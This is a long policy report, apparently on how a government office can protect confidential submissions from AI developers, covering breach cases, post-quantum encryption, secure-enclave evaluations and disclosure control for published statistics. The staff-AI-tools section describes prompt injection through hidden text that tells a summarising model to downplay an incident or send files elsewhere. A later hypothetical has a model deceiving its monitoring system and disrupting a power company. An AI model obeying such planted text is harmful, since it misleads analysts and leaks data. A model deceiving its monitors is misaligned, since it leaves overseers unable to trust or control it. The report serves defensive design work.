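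CISA found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond the device or copied any data. It had encrypted everything in the system and kept the keys where the intruder could not get them. This is the most encouraging of the four cases, but it is weak evidence for encryption, because the intruder apparently never left the device and so would not have had to defeat it. CISA's clearest mistake was keeping the data on a connected system six months after the plants' duty to submit assessments had expired (in July 2023, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*). It had a reason to keep the data, because Congress might have revived the programme, but it could have kept it offline.

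The email breach at the OCC, the supervisor of US national banks, lasted much longer. *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) cites a draft letter to Congress that put the number of breached mailboxes at about 103 and the start of the breach in May 2023, a month earlier than Tech Monitor's date. The OCC's public notices give neither figure. According to The Paypers, the emails included assessments of banks' cybersecurity and operational weaknesses. These assessments are much like what an AI developer would tell a regulator about its defences.

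Osterman Research's *Identity security weaknesses at The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) reports that the service account the intruder used required only a password. The intruder logged in through a commercial service that hides a user's location. A rule that software accounts may connect only from the agency's own servers could have blocked these logins on the first day, but they continued until Microsoft noticed them after about 21 months. The agency's acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies", according to the OCC (2025). Compartments around the official database would not have helped, because the data was already in staff mailboxes. The OCC most needed a way for examiners to read banks' files without emailing them.

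### Encryption that has to last for years

Someone who records A's upload today can keep the recording and decrypt it years later if the public-key method protecting the file key can be broken by then. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has long expected quantum computers to break the older public-key methods. On 2 December 2026, it warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and urged the owners of the most sensitive government systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which quantum computers are not expected to break.

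The immediate cause was AI. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and aren't an immediate threat to the public. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that outside experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised a quick move. Nobody has publicly named the affected algorithms, and Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the people who know are sworn to secrecy. The Office therefore can't remove only the weak methods, and should assume that any older public-key method could be one of them.

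How much this matters depends on how long the data stays valuable. Suppose A uploads its training method in January 2027 under the older encryption, a rival state records the upload, and the method stays valuable until January 2033. If the state learns to break the encryption in January 2030, it gets three years of use from the method. The Office could not prevent this by re-encrypting its stored copy in 2029, because the state would still have its recording. The Office has to replace the older encryption on uploads before A sends anything that will still need to be secret in the 2030s.

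The stored files are probably in less danger because the Office can encrypt them with AES-256, the method CISA used. It locks and unlocks data with the same secret key, and experts generally expect it to withstand quantum computers. The Office should therefore move uploads, remote viewing and signatures to post-quantum methods first. Signatures matter because the Office keeps some signed statements for ten years. If somebody can forge the older kind of signature in 2031, A could disown a genuine statement from 2027 by calling it a forgery. The Office can prevent this by re-signing its archive with a post-quantum method while the old signatures are still trustworthy.

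The new standards could have flaws too. NIST's main post-quantum encryption standard relies on mathematical structures called lattices, and Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography on 30 November. Anthropic and OpenAI say the undisclosed weaknesses have nothing to do with that research. A cautious system would protect each file key with both an old and a new method, so that an attacker has to break both. It should also let engineers replace either method without rebuilding the whole system. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this agility as the real measure of readiness. Hardware is the hardest part to change. The NSA warns that some devices can't be updated after purchase, so before buying key-storage devices, the Office should check that they can be updated.

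A new receiving body can adopt post-quantum encryption more easily because it has no old systems to convert. Established US agencies are behind schedule in making the change, according to *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds* (Geller, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, and the Office could refuse uploads without post-quantum protection from then on. Until a developer is ready, analysts can read its long-lived secrets at the developer's premises.

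### When staff use AI tools on submissions

An analyst with 400 pages to read will want an AI model to summarise them. If the analyst pastes A's report into a commercial chatbot, the text goes to the chatbot's developer, which may be B. A contract can forbid B to train on the text or look at it, but the Office would still have put one firm's secrets on a competitor's servers. The provider may also keep the conversation, and courts can order it to produce what it keeps, as happened to OpenAI in the news publishers' lawsuit.

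An AI tool inside the Office can let data pass between compartments. If staff connect one search assistant to all four stores, an analyst on A's team who asks about cheaper training could get an answer that draws on D's method. Everyone who can query the assistant effectively has access to all four stores. Its search index also keeps fragments of every document after the Office deletes the originals.

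The submitting firm, A, might also try to influence the tool by hiding white text on a white page that instructs any AI model reading the file to describe the incident as minor. An attacker who had tampered with A's file could instead instruct the model to send the contents elsewhere. The malware check converts pages to images, which removes text hidden in the file's code, but an instruction in faint print would survive. A tool that can only produce text for an analyst to read could at worst give a misleading summary, but one that can also send email or open other files could leak the whole compartment.

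The Office should run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, with no internet connection. Each compartment should have a separate copy, and no copy should retain memory between tasks. This model may be weaker than the best commercial one, and the Office will need engineers to maintain it. Summaries should carry the same label as their source files. Analysts should also read the original of any passage they rely on, because a summary can leave out an awkward sentence and still look complete. The Office can plant hidden instructions in test files to check whether the model obeys them.

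### Detecting a leak

Suppose an administrator mistakenly gives the backup program access to the keys, and at 2 a.m. on 9 March 2027 someone uses the program's account to unlock A's four pages. An automatic check compares each logged opening with the list of approvals. It finds no approval for this one, so it freezes the account and calls the officer on duty.

This check is practical only because so few people have access. With 18 readers and a recorded reason for each opening, an unexplained opening stands out. If all 40 staff could browse freely, the 2 a.m. visit would look like someone working late. The Office can also put in each compartment an invented report that no task would require. Anyone who opens it is either an intruder or an employee looking around without permission.

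If pages leak, individually marked copies can help the Office identify whose copy they came from. The system can vary the spacing or line breaks slightly at ten places in each reader's copy. Two options at each place give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, many more than the Office needs. If a newspaper prints a part with only five of those places, there are 32 possible patterns, and with randomly assigned versions there is about a 42% chance that at least one of the other 17 readers has the same pattern in that part. The Office should never vary the words or numbers, because analysts would then be working from different evidence.

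Marks identify an account, which someone else may have used with a stolen password, so the Office should not accuse an analyst on the basis of a mark alone. Marks are also lost when someone retypes a document, and they can't trace a leaker who describes the method in conversation. If A marks the copy it sends to each government differently, the Office could avoid spending weeks investigating its own staff for a leak that happened in Brussels.

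### Telling the firms and suspending intake

The Office should telephone A the same morning, even though it doesn't yet know whether anyone copied the pages. An early warning gives A a chance to repair its monitoring or withdraw the model before anyone exploits the flaw. Telephoning is safer than email, which an intruder may be reading. The Office should tell the other three developers that there was an intrusion and whether it reached their compartments, but not what A had submitted.

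The agencies in these breaches were much slower. CISA (2024) dated its letters to chemical plants 20 June, 146 days after it discovered the intrusion. The OCC wrote to bank chief executives 61 days after it confirmed its breach. *Making Sense of the SEC Data Breach* (Kimpel, 2017) recounts that the SEC found and patched EDGAR's flaw in October 2016, learned only in August 2017 that traders might have profited from it, and announced the breach that September. Firms can act on a partial warning while investigators take the time they need to work out what an intruder took.

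Early notices can also be too reassuring. In February 2025 the OCC announced that it had resolved an incident affecting a limited number of email accounts and that there was no indication of any impact on the financial sector. Six weeks later it told Congress that the emails held highly sensitive information about banks' finances. A better first notice would have listed what the agency had not yet checked. In April the OCC did offer a useful list of the email domains involved, so that each bank could search its own records for what it had sent.

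Collecting less data can make it harder to notify people of a breach. CISA held the names and birth dates of people whom chemical plants had submitted for terrorism checks, but not their addresses, so it had to ask the plants to pass on the warning. The Office avoids this problem if each developer names a contact reachable at any hour and the Office keeps the contact list where an intruder in the main system can't change it.

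JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sharing information electronically without waiting for the OCC to suspend intake, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Citigroup continued sharing because, according to Banking Dive, it had not been emailing such material, a more practical reason than the one The Paypers gave. Advisers told S&P Global that banks could use paper and flash drives instead, but that these were less efficient.

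The Office should decide in advance when it will stop accepting uploads. Otherwise, the developers will make that decision. In the 9 March example, the Office would close the system to all four developers until it knew how the backup account had obtained a key. The developers would still have to keep their records and send nightly fingerprints, so none of them could use the pause to alter its logs. They could report urgent incidents by telephone, and an analyst would then visit. An outside security firm should confirm that the system is safe to reopen, because the Office has a reason to reopen it too early and a developer under investigation has a reason to keep it closed.

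### Paying for the damage

CISA offered 18 months of identity protection to people whose personal details were at risk. This would not help a company whose security plans were stolen. A developer would also struggle to prove its loss. If a competitor released a better model a year after the theft, the developer would have to show that the competitor had used the stolen method rather than found its own.

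A law could avoid that argument by setting fixed payments for each level of sensitivity, with a total limit of, say, $50 million per breach. That amount would not cover the loss of a leading training method, but the prospect of paying it would give the Office a reason to spend money on security before a breach. If the Office faced a 2% chance each year of paying the maximum, its expected cost would be $1 million a year, and a control that halved the risk would be worth up to $500,000 a year in avoided payments alone. At least part of the money should come from the Office's own budget, because officials have less reason to prevent losses that the treasury covers in full.

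## Analysing data inside secure enclaves

The Office can answer some questions without holding developers' data. A program reads the data inside a secure enclave, where even the computer's operator can't see it, and sends out only the result.

Suppose the Office has 2,000 private questions that test whether models refuse dangerous requests. Developer C's latest model scores well, and the Office wants to know whether C trained it on any of the questions, which would make the score unreliable. C won't hand over its training data while it faces copyright lawsuits. The Office can't give C the questions, because C could train its next model on them. A program could compare the questions with the training data and report only the number of matches. But C and the Office would each want proof that the program does nothing else and that nobody can see the data while it runs.

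### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, which arises when each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The Office needs to search C's data. C needs some assurance that the Office is searching for test questions and not for passages from copyrighted books, and the easiest way to get that assurance would be to read the Office's list.

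Ordinary evaluations protect the developer much better than the evaluator. Evaluators usually send their questions to a model through servers that the developer runs, so the developer can record them. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no records, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back their fully private set.

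Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Volkswagen programmed some of its cars to recognise the official US emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to control emissions properly only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

However, secrecy can make a test worse. After an outside team (now METR) audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the team find more if it had known more about the team's methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can instead tell the evaluators more about the model, and that independence is worth some duplicated work. Once it has the scores, the Office could also discuss its methods with the developer, using a few questions it is ready to retire as examples.

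An enclave can take in both sides' secrets and give each side only what it needs to know, without any person seeing the data. A trusted intermediary could do the same job, but C and the Office would have to agree on someone, and that person could leak everything.

### From the chip's secret to shutdown

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that an enclave's protection starts in the factory. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

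When the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. An operator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data, because the key stays inside the chip. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk.

Encrypted memory does not protect the data if the software inside the enclave leaks it. The machine therefore takes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of each layer of software before that layer starts, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that compares C's data with the questions. The operating system must also have no screen, keyboard or remote login, so that an administrator cannot log in after the measurement and change the program.

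The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains all the fingerprints. The statement includes a random number that the Office has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. It also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. C and the Office use that key to set up encrypted connections, so they know their uploads will reach this enclave and no other machine.

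A fingerprint identifies the software an enclave is running but doesn't show what that software does. Reproducible builds solve this problem because the source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets an identical file with the same fingerprint. The Office can compile the code itself or rely on others to do so, and one honest person publishing a mismatch is enough to expose substituted software. The chip's lowest-level firmware is an exception because its code is secret. Users have to trust the manufacturer for that layer, though they can reject chips running outdated versions.

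C and the Office each compare the attestation with the fingerprints they expect, and upload nothing until all of them match. Both must also approve the comparison program, which the Office can write and test on a mock dataset with the same format as C's but invented contents. Either side can hide code that is a trade secret, provided a tool confirms that the hidden code uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

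Once both sides have approved the program, the enclave runs it and sends the number of matches to the agreed recipient. The enclave then shuts down and destroys the memory key, so neither side's data remains readable on the machine.

### The Gemini tests of 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests of one of its proprietary models in which Google couldn't see the questions and the testers couldn't see the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents them as the first of their kind for a frontier-class model. The accompanying paper by Trask and colleagues gives the technical details.

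The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. AVERI, the nonprofit institute where Brundage works, ran the first test with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language. The prompts AVERI used came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

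The enclave ran in Google's cloud on a single NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used to run AI models, together with an Intel processor that encrypted the machine's main memory. Google uploaded the model's weights over an encrypted connection. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the uploads and approvals. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers in either test.

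The tests show that a large developer will put a commercial model into an enclave and let outsiders query it there. They provide little evidence of how well the enclave worked. The paper gives no scores. It puts the loss of computing speed at less than 5%, but it takes that figure from NVIDIA, which makes the chip, and reports no measurement of its own. Half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the others all belong to organisations that took part.

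AVERI also had to trust Google more than the full design requires. Google's code for running the model used proprietary functions, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all of the code that handled its prompts, and neither could the tool that checks hidden code against the agreed list. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

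Outsiders couldn't produce an identical copy of the operating system either, because each build requires private signing keys. Google does publish the system's source code and expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

These gaps matter more because Google had several roles in these tests. Enclaves are supposed to be safe as long as the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer don't collude against the user. The operator often has no stake in the result, but here the operator was Google, which also owned the model and was the company AVERI needed to keep the prompts from.

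The arrangement probably protects well against accidents, such as prompts landing in a log that engineers later use for training. Such accidents seem common. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it tested. The arrangement protects much less against a developer determined to cheat. For a regulatory test, the Office should therefore use a cloud that the developer doesn't run and have someone independent verify the attestation. It should also block every outgoing connection except the one that carries the agreed result, because it may never get to read all the developer's code.

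The largest models would also need much more hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. The weights alone would need a cluster of 13 chips, and the connections between the chips would need encryption too. Trask and colleagues list such clusters as future work. Until they exist, enclaves will be harder to use for the largest models, which are the ones regulators worry about most.

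### Time and cost

OpenMined had rehearsed the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The pilot's enclave used an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, and public stand-ins took the place of confidential material. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the test data was five rows of a public biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) nevertheless describes the model weights and the biology questions as private.

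The pilot was useful mainly for showing how long the participants needed to reach agreement. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the other 96% of the time writing and approving the evaluation, even though nobody had a real secret to protect. The evaluator could also see the model's entire architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

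Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a developer from passing a test with a cautious model and then selling a different one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for customers to check that they are using the tested model. The enclave signs a record that links the test result to fingerprints of the model, the test program and the test data, and publishes it in a public log. Customers later use the model inside another enclave, which confirms that the model's fingerprint matches the logged one and signs each reply. This works only if the developer also runs its commercial service in enclaves, which would be a much larger commitment than a single test.

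The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. It used an Amazon enclave without an AI chip. The last row of the table applies the measured speeds to a test of 5 million tokens, or about 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | AI chip without an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
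| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Time for 5 million tokens | 31 days | 28 days | 7 hours |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the AI chip's. Most of the extra cost came from doing without an AI chip, since the enclave itself only roughly doubled the price. The AI chip also ran the uncompressed model, which explains much of its higher accuracy.

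The 5-million-token test would cost $290 in the enclave and $6 on the AI chip, so money would hardly matter at this scale. But a regulator deciding before a model's release might not be able to wait a month. Schnabl and colleagues expected that an enclave with a suitable AI chip could cut the cost overhead to about five times. NVIDIA's figure is far lower, at less than 5%, so the Office should measure the overhead on its own tests before promising a deadline.

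### Who should host the machine

In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks on enclaves, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, both of which require physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that each attack uses a small device inserted between a memory module and its slot. Until the key changes, current server enclaves encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an attacker can use the repetitions to work out secrets without breaking the encryption. A software update won't be enough to fix this, because manufacturers would have to change the chips.

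An attacker who steals keys can do more damage than one who steals data. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail can extract a key that Intel's attestations depend on. Someone with such a key could sign a convincing attestation for an enclave that doesn't exist, and C would then upload its training data to the attacker. The same paper describes an attack that uses only software to extract a root secret from a generation of AMD server chips. The data centre therefore needs guards, but they can't stop a software attack, so the Office also has to follow new research and stop using chips that researchers have broken.

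Because physical access is so valuable to an attacker, it matters who owns the building that houses the machine. In the design by Trask and colleagues, the software gives the side that launches the enclave only one special power, which is to turn the enclave off. But a host with the machine in its own building could also attack the hardware.

| Host | Who could tamper with the machine | What they would want |
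|---|---|---|
| C | C's engineers | The Office's private questions |
| The Office | Corrupt staff or an intruder | C's training data |
| A cloud company | The company's staff | Either side's secrets, especially if the company develops AI itself |

C is the worst host for the search of its own data, because it has both a motive to tamper and the engineers to do it. It could also shut the enclave down if it expected an embarrassing answer. The Office has less reason to attack C, but if it were the host, C would have to rely on the physical security of an agency with 40 staff. A cloud company with guarded data centres is probably the best host if it has no stake in the result. Such companies are not easy to find, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models.

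An attestation identifies a chip but doesn't show which building the chip is in. Research on this problem, including *Proof of Cloud* (2025), covers assurance about the data centre where a confidential machine runs. More simply, C and the Office could visit the data centre together, record the chip's identity, seal the machine, and then accept attestations only from that chip. This would protect them from an attacker using a different machine in a laboratory, but not from a corrupt technician.

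The Office could also run the same test on chips from several manufacturers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest. An attacker would then have to break all of them to forge a result without anyone noticing, but could steal the data by breaking any one. If each of three types had a 2% chance of being broken, independently of the others, the chance that all three were broken would be 8 in a million, while the chance that at least one was broken would be almost 6%. Using several types of chip therefore makes sense for a disputed result on less sensitive data, while using a single well-guarded machine makes sense for a valuable training method.

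The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues used an older public-key method to protect the connection to the enclave, but the Office should require the same post-quantum encryption as for ordinary submissions.

### When a mathematical proof can replace the enclave

A zero-knowledge proof lets one side show that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. It relies on mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer. Suppose B has sent the Office a fingerprint of its log of code changes. B could then prove that the log with that fingerprint records human review for 96% of the changes. The Office, a court or a foreign regulator could check the proof without seeing any of the log's entries.

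The method works best when the calculation is simple, the question isn't secret and many people need to check the answer. It doesn't work well for the Office's search of C's training data, because C would run the calculation and would normally see the questions. Bucknall and colleagues found this problem in both zero-knowledge audit schemes they examined, which assumed the developer could see the whole audit.

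Proofs are also slow and expensive for large models. Schnabl and colleagues described an existing method of proving a model's outputs as "orders of magnitude slower", but did not give a price. If a proof took 100 times as long as the ordinary calculation, the 7-hour test on an AI chip would take 29 days and cost about $600 instead of $6. At 1,000 times, it would take more than nine months and cost $6,000. Newer methods may have narrowed the gap since 2025, but for now the Office should plan to use proofs for counts and totals, and enclaves for running models. If it needs a total across several rival firms, they can also use secret sharing, which splits each firm's figure into pieces that reveal nothing on their own.

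### False inputs and revealing outputs

Neither an enclave nor a proof can show that the input is true. C could delete every matching passage from a copy of its training data and upload that copy, and the enclave would correctly report no matches. C would find this harder if it had sent the Office a fingerprint of the data before training began. The Office can also look for outside evidence of missing records, as with any other submission.

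An enclave also can't stop an approved result from giving away too much. A count between 0 and 2,000 has 2,001 possible values, so one run reveals at most about 11 bits. Repeated runs reveal far more. If the Office searches for 2,000 passages and finds 14, then removes one passage from the list and finds 13, it knows that C's data contains the removed passage. It could check a whole library of copyrighted books this way. C should therefore insist on a limited number of runs and a list that the Office can't change between them. An independent expert could read the list and confirm that it contains only test questions.

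It is harder to limit what text reveals than what a count reveals. A model's answers to questions about biological weapons may contain dangerous instructions, so evaluators have to guard the answers as carefully as the questions. Evaluators may also ask for the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, because these let them score the model precisely with fewer runs. Bucknall and colleagues note that the same probabilities can reveal parts of the model's architecture. They suggest that contracts could forbid evaluators from using the probabilities to infer the architecture, but the developer would again have to trust the evaluators to comply.

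Shutting down the enclave, like deleting the data early, leaves a later inspector with no data to examine. The Office should keep the attestation, the program, the result and the fingerprints of both inputs, and C should have to keep the original data until the deadline for appeals has passed. The inspector could then rerun the test.

Requiring both sides to approve the program also gives C a veto. That may be unavoidable when the Office depends on C's cooperation. If the law entitles the Office to an answer, C should be able to object that a program reveals too much, but someone independent should settle the dispute. If C still refuses, it should have to hand over the data another way.

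### Questions that nobody has written yet

Investigators often don't know what to ask until they notice something odd. An analyst who reads C's files might see that all 14 matching questions came from the same supplier, then ask an engineer who the supplier was. The enclave returns only the number 14, so to learn about the supplier, the Office would have to write another program, get C's approval and run the test again. Mock data wouldn't help much, because whoever writes it is unlikely to include a problem nobody has thought of.

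Much of the relevant evidence isn't in a dataset. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine governance records and interview staff, because harm can come from a company's decisions as well as from its models. Analysis in an enclave can show how often C's filter removed test questions from the training data, but not why a manager switched the filter off. Brundage and colleagues consider their two highest levels of assurance not yet feasible, including the level at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

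Enclaves are most useful for questions that the Office asks in the same form every quarter, because it can write and approve a program once and run it many times. When an answer is surprising, analysts still need to visit the firm, read the records and talk to the people who made them.

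## Publishing industry totals without exposing any one firm

Officials must publish some of what they learn from confidential submissions. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The California Legislature also requires the Attorney General to report in the same form on warnings from developers' employees. From 1 January 2028, New York's AI office will have a similar duty to report on incidents, and the New York State Senate's text lets it add anything else it considers relevant to the safety of advanced models.

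These reports go to the governor and legislators, and rival developers will surely read them too. Both states forbid officials to include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. But the reporting rules don't define "anonymized" or "aggregated", or set a minimum number of developers that a total must cover. Because there are so few developers, a report could reveal which firm did what even if officials removed every name.

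### Why removing names fails

In March 2027, A's model deceived its monitoring system and disrupted a German power company. California's next report could describe the incident without naming A, but newspapers would probably have named A already. Leaving out the power company would do little to stop rivals from identifying A, because B, C and D each know that the incident wasn't theirs. If only A and B rely heavily on unreleased models internally, B would know at once that the incident was A's.

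Tables of counts have the same weakness. California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and each report states whether the incident involved internal use. A table combining the two would have eight cells, so if developers reported ten incidents in a year, most cells would contain zero, one or two. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* warns that small counts are risky in administrative records because these records cover most of the eligible population. An outsider can therefore assume that a particular firm is in the data. The same is true of incident reports, which the law requires from every developer of the most advanced models.

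A single total can also expose a firm. Suppose the invented Office publishes only the total computing power that the four developers used for training in the last quarter of 2026. A reports 60 units, B 30, C 4 and D 1, so the total is 95. C and D used less than usual because they were between large training runs. B subtracts its own 30 and learns that A used at most 65, which is about 8% above the actual figure.

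B can probably do better, because it knows that C and D had a quiet quarter. If it can estimate their combined use to within half of the true figure, its guess will fall between 2.5 and 7.5 units. B can then place A's use between 57.5 and 62.5 units, a range narrow enough to help it predict the size of A's next model.

### The p% rule

Statistical offices face this problem whenever a few large companies dominate an industry. Many of them use the p% rule to decide which totals to withhold. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data* recommends it over the alternatives, in a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025). If X is the total, x₁ the largest firm's figure and x₂ the second largest, the office withholds the total when

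X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the total minus the two largest firms' figures. In the example, this is 95 − 60 − 30 = 5. With p set at 15, 15% of 60 is 9. Since 5 is less than 9, the Office should withhold the total.

The rule focuses on the second-largest firm, B, because it can estimate A's figure most closely. C can tell only that A used at most 91 units, and D only that A used at most 94. If B's estimate is too rough to be useful, the other firms' estimates are too. This holds only if rivals don't pool their figures. A consultant who worked for both B and C could subtract their combined 34 units from the total of 95 and work out that A used no more than 61. An office that expects pooling therefore has to subtract those firms' figures as well.

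Simpler tests miss the danger. Many offices require at least three contributors, and the total of 95 passes because it has four. Some also withhold a total if one firm accounts for more than, say, 90% of it. sdcTools gives the example of a total of 100,000 in which the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000. The total passes the 90% test, but the second firm can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the largest firm's figure to within 2%.

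The Office also has to keep the value of p secret. Suppose C and D had used 10 units between them, making the total 100. The remainder of 10 would exceed the required 9, so the Office would publish the total. B would learn that A used at most 70. But if B also knew that p was 15, it could deduce that the remainder was at least 15% of A's figure, so A used at most 70 ÷ 1.15, or about 60.9. An outside inspector should know the value of p, since a captured Office could otherwise set it high enough to hide an embarrassing total.

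The Office cannot calculate which p to choose, because the rule measures how accurately a rival can estimate a figure, not how much harm an accurate estimate would do. At p = 8, it could publish the total of 95, because 8% of 60 is 4.8. If B can already estimate A's computing power to within 5% from satellite images and chip purchases, withholding the total protects A very little. But sdcTools warns that a company that finds its figure exposed may refuse to answer the next survey or, if it has to answer, supply inaccurate data, and developers could do the same.

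### Figures that readers can reconstruct

Readers can sometimes calculate a withheld total from other published totals. In 2026, the four developers used 200, 120, 60 and 20 units. The Office can safely publish the annual total of 400 on its own, because C and D together used 80 units, which is more than 15% of A's 200 units, or 30. But if the Office has already published totals for the first three quarters that add up to 305, anyone can subtract 305 from 400 to get the withheld fourth-quarter total of 95.

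To prevent this, statistical offices also withhold a second figure that would be safe by itself, a practice called secondary suppression. The Office would have to withhold the figure for one of the earlier quarters, but by then those figures would already be public. It should therefore decide at the start of the year whether to publish quarterly or annual figures.

Totals in a table can also reveal the counts inside it. Suppose the Office reports ten incidents, of which seven involved internal use and six involved deception, but withholds the number that involved both. Only three incidents did not involve internal use, so at least three of the six deception incidents must have, and the withheld number is between three and six. For larger tables, offices use software to calculate these limits for every withheld figure.

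### Ranges, delay, merging and consent

The Office has four main ways to publish something about the last quarter instead of nothing.

| Remedy | What the Office publishes | What B can work out about A | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | "50 to 100" | At most 70 for the quarter | Most changes from one quarter to the next |
| Delay | 95, a year later | At most 65, but for an old quarter | Figures recent enough to guide a decision |
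| Merged quarters | 400 for the year | At most 280 for the year | The sudden drop in C's and D's training |
| A's consent | 95 now | At most 65, with A's permission | Any quarter for which A refuses |

A range works only if it is wide enough. For B's estimate of A to be at least 15% too high, the top of the range has to be 99 or more, so "50 to 100" is just wide enough. But readers of that range couldn't tell a total of 55 from one of 95, which is 73% larger. The Office should also fix its ranges in advance, because readers could roughly estimate the true figure from a range drawn around it.

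Delaying publication doesn't stop B from doing the arithmetic, but it makes the answer less useful. The right delay depends on the data. Training can take months, so a figure that is 45 days old may describe a run that is still under way. The Office could wait until the models trained in the quarter covered are on sale, or for up to perhaps a year if the developer never releases them.

Merging cells usually takes the least information away from the reader. For incident reports, the Office could replace the eight cells with two or three broad causes, or combine two years of data. A legislator who wants to know whether deception by models is becoming more common could still find out, though later than with quarterly figures.

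If A agrees to publication, the Office instead applies the p% rule to B, the largest firm that hasn't agreed. The remainder is still 5, but 15% of B's 30 is only 4.5, so the total passes. However, A can refuse whenever a figure would embarrass it, leaving gaps where readers most need data. A's agreement should therefore cover a full year in advance. European foreign trade statistics instead apply special protection only to companies that have asked for it. According to sdcTools, the standard rules would otherwise blank out a very large part of the tables.

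### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one participant's data can change what the public sees. The office adds random noise to the result before publishing it. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one participant's answer, and let M be the method that produces the published result. M satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible results S,

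Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 1, changing A's answer from 60 to 0 can make any result at most about 2.7 times more or less likely. A reader therefore can't be confident which answer A gave, even after combining the result with other information. The p% rule offers no such guarantee because it depends on guesses about what rivals know.

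Four developers are too few for adding random noise to the total to work. If the Office decides in advance that a firm's figure can lie anywhere from 0 to 60, the noise has to be large enough to hide a change of 60. The usual method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 60 divided by ε. If ε is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 60 × √2, or about 85, while the true total is 95, and the published total would be below zero about one time in ten.

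The amount of noise depends on how much one firm could contribute, not on how many firms take part. If 10,000 firms reported the same average as these four, the total would be 237,500 and noise of 85 would change it by less than 0.04%. The US Census Bureau could therefore use differential privacy in the 2020 census, although it drew criticism for distorting small-area figures.

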